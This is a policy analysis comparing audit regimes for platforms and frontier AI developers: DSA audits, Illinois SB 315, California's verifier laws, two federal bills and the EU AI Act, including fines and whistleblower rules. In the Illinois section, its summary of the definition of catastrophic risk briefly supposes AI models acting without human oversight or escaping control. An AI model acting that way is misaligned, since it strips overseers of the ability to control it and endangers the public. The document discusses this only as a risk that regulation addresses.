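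FTI Consulting was stricter with X, giving negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced risks even though the Commission was investigating the same issues. X claimed to have one of the required assessments but never produced it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating.

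BDO's overall opinion of X was negative because of the number of investigations, but KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that BDO gave X no negative opinion on any individual obligation. Someone who compared only the opinions on individual obligations with FTI's might think that X had improved.

Across all the services, the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. This may mean companies are complying better with the law, but the percentages leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, and the second round included four new services. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Of the 23 services in the second round, 19 still received a negative opinion overall.

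The third round came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) warn in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, and the company again refused to check users' ages across its whole site.

OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor too. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the act's audit requirement now covers ChatGPT's search function. If the auditor follows EY's approach, it could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing risks but give no opinion on the model.

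### Does publication discipline companies?

All these schemes are meant to make companies behave better by letting the public see their results. But they could also lead to "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to look more responsible than it is.

Gerchick and colleagues found several likely examples in New York. One audit used no data from real hiring, and every result on its red, yellow and green dashboard was green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed anyone.

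There is also some evidence that publication changes behaviour. In 2024, the companies in the transparency index disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked them for reports. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools after the law took effect, though nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, because the people who replaced the software can also be biased and no law requires employers to publish an audit of them.

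Publication seems to put some pressure on companies, but not much. Pornhub accepted a second bad result, and other companies can often change what the public sees more easily than they can fix the problem. A New York employer could decide that the law didn't cover its tool, an AI developer could stop answering the index's questions, and X could replace its auditor.

Publication makes bad audits easier to catch. Holznagel could criticise EY, and Albert could compare X's two auditors, only because the reports were public. Publication works best if old reports stay available and a company that changes auditors has to explain why. Auditors should also publish how many clients they have passed and failed, so that readers can recognise a firm that has never failed a client.

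## Making audits compulsory and enforcing them

Publishing an audit puts pressure on a company, but most frontier developers can still decline to be audited. A law can require audits and specify what happens when an auditor finds a problem.

### What disclosure laws leave to the company's word

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours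 in New York.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that earlier laws of this kind rely on developers' own documents and compliance reports. Suppose a company writes that specialists attacked its model's filters for four weeks and got no meaningful help with a weapon. California can fine the company if this is materially false, but nobody outside the company has to check. The company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can apparently report that none did.

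Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a company can report only the incidents it notices and recognises as such. The states' attorneys general can sue a company that misleads the public or breaks its framework, but they first need a reason to suspect that it has done so.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, adding a regular outside check on frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make them hire independent auditors. Both parties supported the bill, with votes of 110 to 0 in the state's House and 52 to 5 in its Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

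According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, so it covers much the same companies. The new duty is in section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an auditor every year. The auditor's report has to:

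- state whether the company has substantially complied with the section, which covers its framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its public statements about catastrophic risk
- describe any material departures, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework
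- list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest
- explain the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Illinois act. This should help catch misleading statements, such as the one METR found in Anthropic's August risk report. But the act gives access to "materials" and doesn't mention models or staff. A company could argue that an auditor is entitled to its test records but not to run new tests or interview the testers. It may also make the auditor work in its offices and may restrict note-taking, which could make a disputed finding hard to document.

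Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can, but the act names no independent person to settle disputes. The act lets the company redact the report even when officials ask for access to it. An attorney general who suspects that the redactions hide a violation might therefore have to go to court to find out.

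Illinois's rules on auditor independence are weak. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, can replace it after one year, and can keep a friendly one indefinitely. Illinois does not license these auditors or have anyone repeat a sample of their work. Even Gujarat's old system for auditing factories required auditors to be certified and limited how long a plant could keep the same one.

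The act also sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit. The public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or later.

### Compliance without a limit on risk

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. But the act doesn't set a probability above which a company may not release a model.

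A company could write in its framework that it will release a model if it estimates the yearly chance of such an incident to be below 1%. If it followed its procedures and got an estimate of 0.9%, the auditor would have to find that it had complied. An auditor who thought 0.9% was far too dangerous could add a recommendation, but the company could ignore it without breaking any rule.

Legislators had reasons to stop there. Nobody has an agreed way to measure such a probability, and a number written into a statute could soon look foolish. A compliance audit also gives the state something it can prove in court. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company with a weak framework can still pass the audit.

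### California's verifiers and auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to take steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It must consult working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO will report yearly on its work, starting no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates it.

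The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by 2029. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law requires any company to have an audit. The office of SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". California will therefore have rules for verifiers before it requires anyone to hire them, while Illinois will require audits without licensing the auditors. The two states' rules could work together, since the Illinois act doesn't prevent a company from choosing an auditor on California's register.

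The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered companies a strong reason to volunteer. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The person suing could still win, but only with enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

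This liability shield would have given a developer that expected lawsuits a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption and replaced the certifiers with IVOs.

They then changed who would be in charge. A 2026 version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and one for going well beyond them. The final version gives this work to the existing agency. Without the shield, an IVO will have to find clients who want to impress customers or insurers, or wait for another law to make its work compulsory.

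### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have produced two plans for compulsory audits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would make developers with over $500 million in annual revenue hire a federally licensed IVO. Every six months, the IVO would check whether the company was obeying the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license the IVOs and could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years.

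Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, splits these jobs. A "large" developer would hire an ordinary auditor once a year to check compliance with its framework, much as in Illinois. The auditor would have a right of access to staff, systems and documents. A "very large" developer would also need a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough and report at least every six months.

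The bill classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from the audits. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could miss a dangerous model trained with unusually little computing power.

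Unlike Illinois, both plans define how much risk is acceptable. A company must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail.

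This is a real standard, but a lenient one for very useful models. It would allow a larger chance of disaster as the expected benefits grew, even if the people at risk got few of those benefits. The IVO would also have to estimate both the risks and the benefits, and a small change in a guessed probability could reverse the result.

| Law or proposal | Auditor | Frequency | Who can order corrections | Effect on state law |
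|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any qualified third party | Yearly | Nobody; the auditor recommends | Blocks local rules on frontier models |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed IVO | Every six months | A court, if the company breaks the act | Blocks state laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Any qualified third party | Yearly | A court, or the commerce secretary in an emergency | Blocks state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
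| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, plus a licensed IVO | Yearly audit; IVO reports at least every six months | The same | The same |

Neither federal plan lets an IVO give companies orders. Under the June draft, a company would have to report what it had done about the IVO's recommendations, "if any", and the IVO would give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. The draft would fine a company for failing to hire an IVO or denying it access, but not for rejecting its advice. The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further by having officials write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory and set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Those minimum requirements should make it harder to pass an audit by promising very little.

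### The argument over state laws

Supporters of a federal law want a single set of rules. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, and a company that operates nationally may have to satisfy each of them. The three states share a template, however, so their laws vary less than "patchwork" suggests. Illinois also lets its emergency agency accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state law, if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

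The two proposals would replace different amounts of state law. The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law specifically about developing AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower ban, aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could keep other rules, such as those on protecting minors and on government purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal law. SB 813 might survive, because it puts no duty on developers.

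Timing is a stronger objection to the June draft. The draft would block state laws immediately but give companies a year to hire their first IVO, and both provisions would expire after three years. The country would therefore get about two years of federal audits but go three years without state ones. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, Illinois's first audits would not begin on schedule.

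Critics disagree about whether the plans are too weak or too strict. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry objections to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data that developers would have to share. The press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the July bill as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation. The bill requires IVO assessments only for the largest developers, which meets some of the industry's objections but also means that fewer companies will be assessed on whether their safeguards are adequate.

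Congress seems unlikely to settle this soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, with no later action by September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Other proposals include a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and House plans from November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

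### The European Union's rules

The EU gives more power to a regulator and relies less on a yearly audit. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

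That requirement comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

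Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. A minor update shouldn't need months of new tests, and a shortage of evaluators shouldn't block every release. But the company makes the first judgement about whether a model is "similarly safe", which an outside evaluator would be useful for checking. It could also offer evaluators a short deadline and little access, then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to look closely at how the company searched for evaluators, as well as whether it found one.

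The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the EU shares part of Illinois's problem.

The AI Office's own powers are the main difference. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, it can:

- demand documents and information from the developer
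- evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk
- require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code
- make the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model

These powers took effect in August 2026. The office can use them even if a company's auditor has found no problem, so a developer can't avoid them by choosing a lenient evaluator. Their value will depend on whether the office has enough skilled staff to use them.

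### How large the fines are

Illinois can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The smallest company the act covers earns just over $500 million a year, so its maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Both federal plans would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table gives the largest possible fine as a share of annual revenue.

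| Penalty | $500 million company | $5 billion company | $50 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| One $3 million fine | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| $1 million a day for a year | 73% | 7.3% | 0.73% |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| EU maximum | About 3% | 3% | 3% |

Unlike a single fine, a daily fine grows the longer a company delays its audit. Under the Illinois act, a company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of up to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. The company might save money by paying the fine, though it would also attract the attorney general's attention and some bad publicity. If the fine were $1 million a day, it would exceed the cost of the audit within a few days.

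Even a daily fine of up to $1 million may be too small for the richest companies. Suppose a developer would lose $40 million in profit by delaying a launch for a month to finish the tests it promised. If it launches anyway and finishes the tests 30 days later, the maximum fine is $30 million, so it still gains $10 million by breaking its promise. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have to break the law for 1,500 days, or about four years, before fines of $1 million a day added up to the EU maximum.

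Penalties for filing violations are smaller. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The penalty for a missing or false statement can be $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of $10,000 a day for a similar violation.

The main fines are all maximums, and Illinois ties the amount to the severity of the violation. Prosecutors might also find several violations in one audit. But unless the fine grows with revenue, a company is likely to worry less about it than about a power to stop the company from using a model.

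### What happens after a bad audit

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all of these regimes promises that its staff won't widely use a new model until outsiders have tested whether it could help make a biological weapon. Its staff then use a new model widely for three months without that test.

No law in California or New York requires an outside audit that might uncover this. The state would probably learn of it from an employee or after an accident. If the attorney general could prove that the company had violated its framework, the state could seek a fine.

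In Illinois, the auditor should find that the test is missing, report the omission as a material departure and recommend a remedy. The company would have 30 days to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Customers could ask questions or leave. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, could sue for up to $1 million, because a company violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework. The act gives no one the power to make the company stop using the model while it does the test.

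Under the June draft, the IVO would report to CAISI. Within 30 days of the audit, the company would file its own response, along with the IVO's opinion of that response. CAISI could order another audit to check whether the company had fixed any problems, and could refer the case for prosecution. A court could order the company to obey its framework. The public might see very little of this, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and has CAISI publish only summaries of findings across companies.

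The FRONTIER Act would combine publication with stronger enforcement. The company would publish a redacted version of the auditor's yearly report but would have to send officials an unredacted copy. The IVO would also send its report directly to the government, and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by finding again that the danger existed. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic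 risk. It could therefore limit improvised actions like the export controls of June 2026, if officials justified them on those grounds.

In the EU, the company would have to explain the missing test to the AI Office, unless one of the code's exceptions applied. The office could test the model itself, order the company to reduce the risk and fine it for refusing.

The outcomes would differ more if the company had kept every promise but the auditor still thought the model too dangerous. The Illinois auditor would report compliance, because that audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. An IVO under either federal plan could report that the company's precautions were inadequate, and the AI Office could act on a serious, well-supported concern about the model, so these regimes offer some protection against a weak framework.

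### Lawsuits by people who are harmed

The fines would not compensate anyone the model had injured. The Illinois act gives individuals no right to sue over a violation, but it does not affect their other legal rights. A victim could still sue the company for negligence, arguing that it had failed to take reasonable care.

An audit report could help either side in a lawsuit. If the auditor had warned about the missing biology test a year before an accident, the victim could use the report to show that the company knew about the gap. A clean report could support the company's argument that it had been careful. Without a legal presumption like the one in the early version of SB 813, a court could still ask how much access the auditor had and whether the safeguards had changed since the audit.

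Companies may respond by fighting over the wording of reports, with their lawyers pushing for "opportunity for improvement" instead of "serious failure". This is a reason for auditors to use fixed categories and keep their drafts, so that a regulator can see whether a finding became milder after the company read it.

The June draft would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim who had suffered serious physical injury, or the family of someone who had died, would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. Even with that evidence, an IVO that had followed the government's rules would not be liable.

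Some protection is reasonable, because an organisation with 50 employees can't insure itself against a disaster costing billions of dollars, and few qualified people might apply for a licence if liability were unlimited. But near-total immunity would remove one of the few financial reasons to be thorough, particularly for an auditor that the company chooses and pays. A cap on damages, perhaps at a multiple of the audit fee, would keep some of that incentive. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no immunity. That bill relies more on licences, which an IVO would lose if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

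### Protecting employees who speak up

An auditor who doesn't know that a model exists can't ask for its test results. Employees can reveal that it exists if they can do so without losing their jobs.

The Illinois act forbids developers to punish "covered employees" who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered the untested model might not qualify. The state's general Whistleblower Act may help, since SB 315 amends it to cover good-faith reports of violations.

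Large developers in Illinois must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

The June draft would protect more people, including contractors and former employees. Anyone punished by a company could complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double the lost pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make workers waive these rights or settle disputes in private arbitration. EU law likewise protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

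The FRONTIER Act has no section on retaliation. It would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially. But confidentiality would do little to protect an employee if only a few people knew about the incident.

Both the Illinois act and the June draft list the people to whom an employee can safely speak, but neither includes outside auditors. An engineer who told the state about the untested model would therefore have stronger legal protection than one who told the auditor the company had hired to look for it. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors and IVOs to the lists.
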